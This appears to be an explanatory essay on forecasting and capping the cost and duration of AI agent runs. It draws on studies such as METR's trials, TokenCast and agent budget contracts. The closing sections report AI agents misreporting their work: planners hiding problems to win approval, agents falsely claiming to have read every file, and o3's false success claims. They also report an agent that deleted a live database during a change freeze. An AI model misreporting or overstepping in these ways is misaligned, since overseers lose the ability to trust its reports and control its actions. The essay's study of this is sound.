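The average ratio is 1.51, well above the median, because one job took three and a half times as long as planned. A company that pays for many migrations should budget with the average, or a few very late jobs will use up the money. Ten cases are also too few to estimate the worst outcomes well, and the next migration could overrun by more than any of them.

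Jørgensen reports that estimates based on similar projects are more accurate if the historical data are relevant. He also recommends using past errors to decide how wide a range should be. Britain's government adopted a related method and adds an allowance for optimism to estimates for transport projects. This shows that Flyvbjerg persuaded officials, but not that their forecasts improved.

The accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the new one. But the students with the computer assignment, who usually finished schoolwork about one day before the deadline, finished this short assignment several days before it. Buehler and colleagues point out that predictions based only on past habits would have been far too pessimistic.

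A planner who wants approval can also manipulate the method. She can pick the ten most successful migrations as comparison cases, or lower her initial estimate because she knows that someone will increase it. The method works better if the reviewer chooses the comparison cases and has records of the planner's earlier estimates.

### Forecasting the effect of AI tools

A reference class is hard to find when the way of working is new. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI coding tools run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had known for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly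 assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. It increased that time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, the developers still thought AI had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers misjudged how AI tools would affect their completion times but, as with the theses, they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't.

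The slowdown may have been specific to the setting. The developers knew their code very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the projects were large. According to METR (2025), the conclusion that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up is more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

The next experiment, which began in August 2025, supports that caution. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals ranged from a speedup to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

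The true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. The time measurements were also unreliable when developers did other work while an agent ran. Becker and colleagues think AI probably speeds these developers up now, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much. The new results don't make the 2025 forecasts accurate, because those forecasts were about the earlier tools.

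People's own reports do not settle the size of the gain either. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people used AI for extra tasks that mattered less. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the increase.

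METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that the staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with the work they do.

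## How accurate are language models' estimates of their own cost and duration?

An agent that writes a budget into its plan is usually forecasting its own work, as the students and developers in these studies did. The migration plan contains three such forecasts: 40 dollars, two hours and 3 million tokens. Researchers have tested forecasts of tokens and time by asking a model for an estimate, letting it do the job, and comparing the estimate with what the job actually took.

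### Forecasting tokens before the work starts

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Each model worked on every problem four times. In separate runs, it made three forecasts of how many tokens each problem would take. Before forecasting, the agent could read the project's files and run its existing tests, but not fix anything. It then estimated its input tokens (the text the model reads) and output tokens (the text it writes) for each stage of the work, such as debugging. The prompt included one worked example by a person.

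The forecasts were only slightly informative. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, from Kimi K2. METR's developers reached about 0.6 when they forecast their own working time, although correlations from such different sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable.

Every model also tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed in a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions. A reviewer could use such forecasts to pick out jobs likely to be expensive, but not to choose between two similar plans.

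Forecasting also costs money, because the agent explores the project first. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the job's cost on its forecast, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 32%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the job's cost and still forecast less accurately than Sonnet 4.5.

### Why input tokens drive the bill

An agent's software resends the conversation with every call, so the total input grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose the migration agent's conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per call. Over 50 calls, the model reads 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 2.55 million. Over 100 calls, it reads 10.1 million, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input.

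Providers charge much less for input tokens that they have cached after the model first processed them. At the prices Bai and colleagues list for GPT-5, a million cached input tokens cost 12.5 cents, compared with 10 dollars for a million output tokens. But cached tokens can be so numerous that they still make up most of the bill. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were the largest cost at every stage of the work.

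The agent can therefore save money by keeping long results out of the conversation. If it printed all 12,000 customer records there, it would pay for them again on every later call.

### How much the cost varies between runs

The cost of running the same agent on the same problem can vary widely. On average, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

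Four runs are too few to show how often an agent gets badly stuck. If this happens in 15% of runs, a set of four will contain no such run about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 52%).

Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, by about 2 million for Kimi K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5. So if the migration agent goes well over its forecast, the administrator has reason to check whether it is stuck.

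### Forecasting seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text. The tasks took 1 to 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
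| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically gave estimates four to six times too long. The two small models usually underestimated, and their estimates had no reliable relationship to the actual times. OLMo3-7B overestimated how long easy tasks would take, but its estimates for the hardest tasks were about 39% of the actual time.

The models could nearly always tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs, and the models were right on these only 46–58% of the time. In 11 of these pairs, the task rated as more complex finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. Garikaparthi concludes that models judge duration by how complex a task seems, but the evidence is weak because the other three models got about half of the 11 pairs right. The differences in duration can also be too small to matter to a reviewer. In one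 pair, the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

The models also couldn't reliably report how long they had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. In six longer jobs with software tools, forecasts were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Afterwards, GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes. An auditor should therefore take durations from the timestamps in the trace rather than from the model.

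### Forecasting how long people will take

A plan may also need people's time, such as half an hour for the administrator to check the copied records. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes human experts would need for various tasks, and gave them some known times as a guide.

On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer jobs well. This comparison is rough because the benchmark has only four time categories, assigned using experts' estimates. On Cybench, a set of competition security puzzles, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Cybench records how long the first successful solution took, so even a good estimate for a typical expert would look too long.

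BRIDGE itself is a statistical method that infers human time from the results of AI models that have attempted a task. It estimates a model's chance of success as

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Liu and colleagues found that each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. This test left out puzzles that no model had solved. A planner also can't use the method for a new job, because many models have to attempt the job first.

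Even a correct estimate of how long a task takes a person would be a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the SWE-bench Verified problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

### Why are token forecasts too low and time forecasts too high?

Both studies tested GPT-5, which underestimated its token use and overestimated its time. But the token study used long jobs, the time study mostly used single replies, and neither collected both estimates for the same task. Whether a model guesses too high or too low may therefore depend on the length of the job rather than on whether it is estimating tokens or time. OLMo3-7B's estimates are consistent with this, since they were too long for easy tasks and too short for hard ones. The overestimates on Cybench fit less well, because some of its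 puzzles took people many hours.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the models' token forecasts were too low because they stayed too close to the worked example in the prompt. They removed the example for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still reliably followed the instructions without it. The forecasts became even lower, and their correlations with actual use fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had improved the forecasts and wasn't the cause of the error.

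Two other explanations are plausible but untested. One is that models don't allow for rereading. In the example of the growing conversation, a planner that expects 50 calls and needs 100 will underestimate its output by a factor of two but its input by a factor of four. This would explain why the input forecasts were worse.

The other explanation is that models add up the normal cost of each stage and leave out setbacks. If a job has five stages and each has an 80% chance of going normally, all five will go normally only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A forecast based on normal costs will then be too low in about two jobs out of three, even if the figure for each stage is the most likely one. Buehler's students made a similar mistake.

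Garikaparthi argues that models give long time estimates because they have no clock and don't know how fast their hardware is, so they rely on what their training data contain about human work. This explanation is reasonable, since a person would need minutes for many of these tasks, but the study didn't test it. A researcher could do so by telling a model how many tokens it generates per second and checking whether its estimates improve. Garikaparthi tested only one explanation for the time estimates, that models rely on how complex a task appears, and only GPT-5's results clearly supported it.

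Much of the migration's two hours may be copying time, which depends on the databases rather than the model. The agent could get a better estimate by timing a copy of 500 records to a test database.

### Updating a forecast during the run

The early calls of a run provide information that is unavailable at the start. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses this information to revise its forecast after every call. The program learns from records of earlier runs and makes no calls to a language model, so its forecasts add only about 33 milliseconds of computing to a typical run.

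The predictor's inputs include the task description, the tokens used so far, the trend over recent calls, and any failed tests or tool errors. The size of the last call's input, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls without progress were among the most useful inputs for predicting the remaining cost. A written list of steps can therefore help with forecasting as well as review.

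TokenCast also accounts for rereading. It divides a run into segments and describes each one by its number of calls *n*, the growth *g* of the conversation, and a remainder *b*. If the conversation has length *L* when the segment starts, the segment costs

*C* = *nL* + *b*.

When segment B follows segment A, it starts with a conversation of length *L* + *g*ₐ, so its *n*ᵦ calls reread a total of *n*ᵦ × *g*ₐ tokens that A added. For example, if the backup step adds 20,000 tokens to the conversation and 30 calls follow, those calls reread a total of 600,000 tokens from the backup step.

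Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs across four benchmarks and six models. They compared it with the model's own forecast and with a baseline, the median token use in earlier runs of the same model on the same benchmark. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. The last column gives the error for forecasts of remaining use, made after each call.

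| Model | Before the run: TokenCast / model / median | During the run: TokenCast / model / median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 152 / 179 | 80 / 126 / 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 151 / 139 / 171 | 89 / 122 / 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 / 164 / 193 | 70 / 132 / 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 213 / 195 / 232 | 106 / 158 / 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 192 / 221 / 284 | 124 / 173 / 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 272 / 265 / 302 | 152 / 214 / 218 |

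Before the run, the models' own forecasts had errors 12–22% smaller than the simple baseline's. TokenCast had no clear advantage at that point. Its error was on average 2.2% larger across all four benchmarks than that of the best alternative, which was sometimes one of three other prediction methods. During the run, its error was 27.8% smaller.

GPT-5.4's forecasts were still far from exact. Their average error was 30% of average use before the run and 28% of average remaining use during it. Forecasts of total use improve during the run mainly because less of that use is still unknown.

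Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, is the newest model in these studies. Its forecasts of its own use, made before a run on SWE-bench Verified, were off by 36% of average use, compared with 32% for GPT-5.4, so a newer model didn't guarantee better forecasts. But Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small, and Bai and colleagues found that forecasts improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026.

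TokenCast works best with records of similar jobs. On kinds of task missing from its training data, its error for remaining use was 47% larger than that of the models' own forecasts. With 20 tasks of the new kind added, its error was 15% smaller. A company could therefore benefit from it after recording 20 migrations, but not when planning its first.

### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose the company rehearses the migration 20 times on a copy of the data. Seventeen runs cost $30 each. In the other three, the agent keeps retrying a failed step and spends $200 per run. The planner could honestly declare either the median, $30, or the average, $55.50, though no run cost close to the average. The administrator couldn't tell from either figure that some runs cost $200.

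The choice of statistic can also change which plan looks better. Suppose that loading the backup file directly always costs 50 dollars. Copying the records has a lower median cost but a slightly higher average cost, and its 90th percentile, the amount that nine runs out of ten don't exceed, is 200 dollars. A company that runs hundreds of migrations can compare averages, but an administrator with 100 dollars for one migration should compare 90th percentiles and load the file.

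With a 90th percentile estimate, she knows how much to set aside if she accepts a one-in-ten risk of needing more. The remaining runs could cost 210 dollars or 2,000, and only a cap would limit the amount. She would also ask what makes some runs so expensive if she saw a range of 30 to 200 dollars. The planner might then limit the retries and remove most of the risk.

But models, like people, make their ranges too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for ranges that should have contained the actual use 90% of the time. Ranges given before the run contained it only 52.7% of the time, worse than the 60–70% that Jørgensen reports for software developers. Ranges given during the run contained it 77.0% of the time.

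TokenCast's ranges did better, at 82.0% before the run and 91.2% during it. Before the run, they were about twice as wide as the models' ranges. The researchers had adjusted TokenCast's ranges, but not the models', using results from a separate set of tasks. A reviewer who keeps an agent's earlier forecasts and bills can make a similar adjustment. She can work out how much wider the old ranges needed to be to contain nine out of ten bills, then widen the new range by the same proportion.

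## What does a declared budget guarantee?

Only a cap limits the cost of a run that goes far beyond its forecast. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Its developers had set no spending limit and noticed only when a bill for $47,000 arrived. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 open-source agent projects. The worst case cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for such reports, so the collection shows that overruns recur, but not how common they are.

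### Counting before and after each call

The simplest cap uses a running total. The software adds the cost of each call to the model after the call is made, and allows no more calls once the total reaches the limit. The last call can still push the total past the limit, as in Avilla's ten-cent session.

To prevent this, the software can set aside the most a call could cost before making it, then return the unused part afterwards. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the software refuses the call. Khan's software does this and never exceeded the cap in 160 test runs. By default it sets aside four to six times what calls turn out to cost, so with 5 dollars left it might refuse a call that would have cost 1 dollar. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand removes most of this excess but adds one to two seconds per call.

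The method is unreliable for models that reason before they answer. Providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens, but the usual limit on reply length may not cover them. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning controls.

Agents that share a budget can also overspend together. Suppose 5 dollars are left, and two agents check the total at the same moment before making calls that cost 4 dollars each. Both checks pass, so the agents spend 8 dollars. When Khan reproduced this, agents with an unprotected shared counter overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when only one agent at a time could check and update the counter. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, also counts each agent's use against the budget of every agent above it, so an agent can't escape its budget by starting helpers.

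### Stopping a call that is under way

Checks between calls can't stop a single call that runs too long. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj found this problem in their own software for running agents (*Bounded Loops*, 2026). One job had a limit of 120 seconds, but a single attempt ran for more than 300 because the software checked the time only before each attempt. An unrelated default setting eventually ended it. The software now stops waiting for an attempt when the job's time runs out.

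Software can track elapsed time during a call, but often not the number of tokens used. Ye and Tan point out that many providers report total use only after a reply is complete, even if they stream the reply. A developer can still cap the length of each reply, which limits how far the last call can exceed the budget.

Bhardwaj and colleagues never interrupt the check that decides whether a step succeeded, because an unfinished check can't show the result. A run can therefore last for the declared time plus the time allowed for one check. These two times are equal by default in their software, so an administrator who closes the web shop for a migration with a two-hour limit may have to keep it closed for four hours.

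### Keeping a reserve for the handover

If an agent stops without recording its progress, the next one may start from the beginning with the same budget and stop at the same point. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore keep back some time for a final turn, in which the agent writes down what it has done. If *W* is the declared limit and *r* the reserve, then

(*W* − *r*) + *r* = *W*.

With a limit of 120 minutes and a reserve of 10, work stops after 110 minutes and the handover must end by minute 120. Adding the reserve to the limit would be simpler, but the run could then last longer than the administrator approved. If a person triggers the emergency stop, the agent gets no final turn.

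### Dividing a budget among agents

Ye and Tan put the budget in a contract with seven components, written *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). A contract for the migration might look like this:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| *I*: what the agent receives | The addresses of the two databases |
| *O*: the form and minimum quality of its output | A report that accounts for every record |
| *S*: the tools and skills it may use | Reading the old database, writing to the new one, changing one setting |
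| *R*: limits on resources | 40 dollars and 3 million tokens |
| *T*: the start time and duration | Two hours from 1:00 |
| Φ: conditions for success | All records copied, application switched |
| Ψ: conditions for stopping | A limit reached, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

Assumptions such as the frozen writes have no component of their own.

An agent that passes parts of its work to others gives each of them a smaller contract. The budgets *b*ⱼ in these contracts must fit inside the total *B*:

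Σ *b*ⱼ ≤ *B*.

Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% of the total budget in reserve. The main agent can divide the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or according to what each agent requests. In the migration, it might reserve 4 of the 40 dollars and give 6 to the backup, 24 to the copying and 6 to the switch. If the backup costs only 4 dollars, the unused 2 return to the reserve, which then has 6 dollars for any step that needs more.

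This rule guarantees that the allocations fit within the total, but not that the spending does. Ye and Tan report no violations in 50 trials with three agents each, yet in one trial an agent allocated 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. If several agents overshoot, their combined spending can exceed the total.

Ye and Tan measured their largest token saving on 70 programming problems, where one agent wrote code and another tested it. Under a contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the software showed them how much they had used. Without a contract, they had six rounds and no token limit, and were not shown their use. Average use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule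 out a real loss.

The token cap can't have caused the saving. Token use under the contract had a standard deviation of about 3,200, so none of the 70 runs can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, far below the cap. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the information about the budget, or both. In the trials with three agents, quality varied much less under contracts, but mainly because one run without a contract failed badly. The experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which newer models have since replaced.

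### Calculating the worst case in advance

Bhardwaj and colleagues give each step a maximum number of attempts, with a separate check after each attempt. If a step uses all its attempts without success, the software can return to an earlier step and run it again, along with every step that depends on it. The repeated steps get fresh attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a *repair*. If the whole plan may have at most *R* repairs, and step *v* may have *m*ᵥ attempts per round, the total number of attempts *A* satisfies

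*A* ≤ (*R* + 1) Σ *m*ᵥ.

The migration has three steps. Each step allows up to three attempts and the plan allows one repair, so there can be at most (1 + 1) × (3 + 3 + 3) = 18 attempts. If each attempt uses no more than 100,000 tokens, the plan uses at most 1.8 million tokens, which is within its budget of 3 million. This token maximum holds only if something enforces the limit on each attempt. The true maximum may be lower. For example, if the repair returns to the copying step, the backup doesn't run again and the maximum is 15 attempts.

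Such a plan starts with one repair and nine attempts. Each attempt reduces the number of attempts left. The repair can restore that number to nine, but only once, because the plan can't regain a repair after using it. If each attempt ends, the plan therefore eventually runs out of both and must stop.

That argument fails if each step has its own repair limit and restarting a step resets its count. Suppose the backup and the copying may each request one repair. The copying fails and restarts the backup, and then the backup fails and restarts the copying. Each restart resets the restarted step's count, so the two can restart each other forever without exceeding either limit. A single counter for the whole plan would stop them after one repair. The software has to keep that counter in a permanent record, because a crash would reset a counter held in memory.

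Another rule stops an agent that has made several attempts in a row without changing anything. In one test with a limit of ten attempts, the rule stopped a stalled job after three. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all 13 cases that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. They used a simple program in place of an agent, so the results confirm that the software counts attempts correctly but don't show how agents behave.

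### Limits that nothing enforced

Bhardwaj and colleagues report six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it. For example, the rule about unchanged attempts couldn't work properly for agents that ran as separate programs. The software compared the files after each attempt with a copy made before the first one, so once an agent had changed anything, every later attempt appeared to make progress, even if it changed nothing.

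The faulty enforcement had also hidden that most of the time limits were too short. Of the 69 jobs in their catalogue, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts. Tests didn't reveal the problem because the test program needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, so proper enforcement would have stopped most of these jobs during the first or second attempt.

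Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend checking every declared limit by removing the code that enforces it and seeing whether a test fails. An administrator who can't change the code can instead set a ten-cent cap on a trial run and see whether the agent stops.

### Stopped between the copy and the switch

Even a cap that works perfectly can leave the company in trouble. Suppose copying the records uses the last of the 40 dollars. All 12,000 records are in the new database, but the application still uses the old one, which is read-only. The web shop can't take orders, and the agent can't make another call to fix it.

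The administrator can lift the freeze, but the next order will then exist only in the old database, and the copy will be out of date. She can also change the setting herself, provided the agent's handover note confirms that the records match. Either way, somebody has to be available when the agent stops. A safer executor would check, before the copying starts, that the remaining budget covers the copying, the switch and a test order. Bhardwaj and colleagues' proof shows only that a run stops, whatever state it leaves behind, so it doesn't help here.

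The harm an action does also has little to do with how much of the budget it uses. One short command can delete the customer table, which may take two hours to copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, during a change freeze the agent had acknowledged. A spending cap is unlikely to prevent a deletion that costs so little, but a read-only login would.

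A tight cap may make an agent less careful. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists scarce time and money among the pressures on agents, because an agent without enough time or money for every safety check has to fail the task or skip some checks. In the migration, the full comparison of records comes just before the switch, when little of the budget is left.

### Choosing the cap

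In the earlier example of 20 rehearsals, 17 runs cost 30 dollars and three cost 200. If the expensive runs eventually succeed, three possible caps would have these results:

| Cap | Runs that finish | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 17 of 20 | $31.50 |
| $100 | 17 of 20 | $40.50 |
| $200 | 20 of 20 | $55.50 |

The 100-dollar cap is the worst choice because it results in more spending than the 40-dollar cap but no more finished runs. The 40-dollar cap saves 160 dollars on each expensive run compared with the higher cap, so the higher cap is better only if restoring the shop after an unfinished migration and repeating the work would cost more than that.

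She will rarely have 20 rehearsals, and a model's own range is likely to be too narrow. Bhardwaj and colleagues based their new time limits on 31 attempts by real agents. They allowed 90 seconds for each permitted attempt, somewhat above the 75th percentile of 72.5 seconds. The slowest attempt was a poor guide because it took 178 seconds in one set of runs and 271 in the next, and a limit based on it would almost never have taken effect.

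Ye and Tan measured how tighter limits can reduce accuracy. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, compared with 86% when it had 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning. They also suggest a warning when usage reaches, for instance, 80% of the limit. In the migration, this would alert the administrator when spending reached 32 dollars, while she could still raise the cap or have the agent stop at a safe point.

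### How agents use a budget they can see

Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight token limit stated in the prompt. Showing an agent its remaining budget can still improve how it uses that budget.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) gave web search agents a running count of their remaining tool calls, with advice on how to use them. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, though some gains were within the margin of error. Without the count, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 14 searches when allowed 100, and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. With the count and a limit of ten searches, it answered 12.8% correctly and cost about a third less. But under the same limit, it cost 6.8 cents per question with the count and 5.2 cents without it, so a visible budget can also increase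 spending.

Agents are worse at dividing a budget among several problems. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), they could track a shared budget as they worked, but they rarely changed strategy in response. When the budget was tight, overspending on other problems was the main reason most models missed ones they could have solved. With a looser budget, the most common failure for four of the models was stopping after partial progress.

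Agents also notice too late that a task is failing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget limit, then replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

Stopping each run when the model first predicted that success was impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Requesting a prediction at every step also uses tokens, which would reduce the saving. For the migration, the executor could request predictions only before steps that are hard to reverse, and report a prediction of failure to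 the administrator instead of stopping automatically.

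## Can annotations written by the planner itself be trusted?

An agent that predicts success while its run is failing may have misjudged its chances, answered without checking its progress, or learned to answer confidently because its training rewarded that. A false annotation in a plan can have the same causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Error, carelessness and incentive

Suppose the planner declares that writes to the old database are frozen when they aren't. This could happen in several ways:

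| Cause | How the false annotation came about | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The planner read the maintenance calendar, which was out of date | Better information or a more capable model |
| Carelessness | The planner could have read the database's transaction log but never opened it | Requiring the check or making it easier |
| Incentive | The planner saw the billing program's entries in the log and left them out, because reviewers send back plans that mention problems | Changing what the planner gains from approval |

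The causes can combine. For example, training that rewards fast answers gives a model an incentive to be careless. An incentive can also affect plans without any intention to deceive, since a model whose training favoured plans that looked safe may write such plans out of habit.

The trace is the best evidence of carelessness, because it shows whether the planner opened the log. If the planner did open it, missing information can't explain the false annotation, though a misreading still could. The direction of the mistakes is weaker evidence. An incentive should make plans look safer and seem to need fewer resources than they do, but ordinary optimism, like that of the students in Buehler's study, has the same effect.

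The most direct way to test an incentive's effect is to change only the incentive. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this with 477 tasks that put an agent under pressure, from sources such as a message, a tool's response or a usage quota. Each task is paired with a version without the pressure. An auditor compares the agent's report with what the agent had seen and done. If false reports are more common under pressure, the pressure is probably the cause.

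Comparing two versions of a task wouldn't reveal an incentive from training, because a trained habit would affect both. To find such an incentive, researchers could train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for getting plans approved and the other for accurate annotations. *DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as misrepresentation in pursuit of the agent's objectives, so to show that a false statement is deceptive, researchers would also have to show that it served a goal.

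### Steps that could not work

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested plans that did not need a reviewer's approval. Its 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds, were written in PDDL, a planning language that, like STRIPS, lists every action's preconditions and effects. The models saw only an English version of each task, and a program checked their steps against the PDDL.

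Four models wrote complete plans using six prompting methods. Depending on the method, 46–64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained a step whose preconditions were false at that point. GPT-4o did best when told to reason step by step, solving 77.5% of these tasks. The English descriptions included every rule and the starting situation, so these failures look like plain errors.

In other runs, the models acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time. Their instructions advised checking when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions. The best agent solved only 40% of the solvable tasks. The models' apparent carelessness can't fully explain these poor results, because all four did better when they wrote the entire plan without inspecting anything.

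Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models could answer that the goal was unachievable. They gave that answer in 32 of 360 attempts at these tasks (8.9%) and in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Submitting a plan implies that it can work, and the models submitted plans almost regardless of whether the task could be solved.

Training that rewards an attempt more than a refusal could produce such one-sided mistakes. The difficulty of the question could also produce them, because a planner needs only one plan to show that a goal is achievable but must rule out every plan to show that it isn't. When the models wrote complete plans, 13 of their 22 correct refusals came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. This suggests that difficulty matters, though it doesn't rule out an effect of training. The models were older and hadn't been trained in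 long reasoning, so current models may do better.

### Declared steps and actual steps

An agent may not follow its own plan, even when the plan is workable. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this with three models on four benchmarks. Each agent wrote a plan and kept it in its prompt while working, but nothing forced it to follow the steps. Agents carried out all the declared steps in order in 12–68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, agents followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

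These figures are rough. A program matched the actions to the plan, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of two human readers (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The readers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). A single skipped step also counted as a failure, even if the agent had a good reason to skip it.

Agents depart from their plans in ordinary use too. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, on average, 28% of planned actions had no counterpart of the same type in the log. Developers were no more likely to correct the work later when the agent had departed further from its plan, so a departure alone doesn't indicate a problem.

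Agents ordinarily drift from their plans, so a gap between plan and action is weak evidence of deceit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes SPADE-Bench as a benchmark for strategic deception that scores this gap while agents work under pressure with simulated tools. Such a test can reveal an incentive only if the gap grows with the pressure.

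### Reports that claim too much

In their own study, Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models, without pressuring them, to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or a billing service's code, and report how much they had covered. The tool calls showed which files each model had opened. The standard was lenient, since a model got credit for a whole file if it saw one line found only in that file. All the files also fitted within the amount of text each model can process at once.

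Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files, and in 19.6% it admitted to them. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Each agent had the information it needed to report accurately, because its own record showed what it had opened. Carelessness can explain these reports, since an agent may not check that record before it writes. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may also reward reports for looking complete, but they didn't test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks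 and rewarding honest admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage or hid the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The study can't show whether agents' mistakes all made them look better. It put every complete review in one category whatever the report claimed, so it didn't count agents that read everything but reported reading less. If such underreporting turned out to be rare, an incentive would be a more likely explanation for overclaiming. The rates also come from demanding reviews, because the researchers found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

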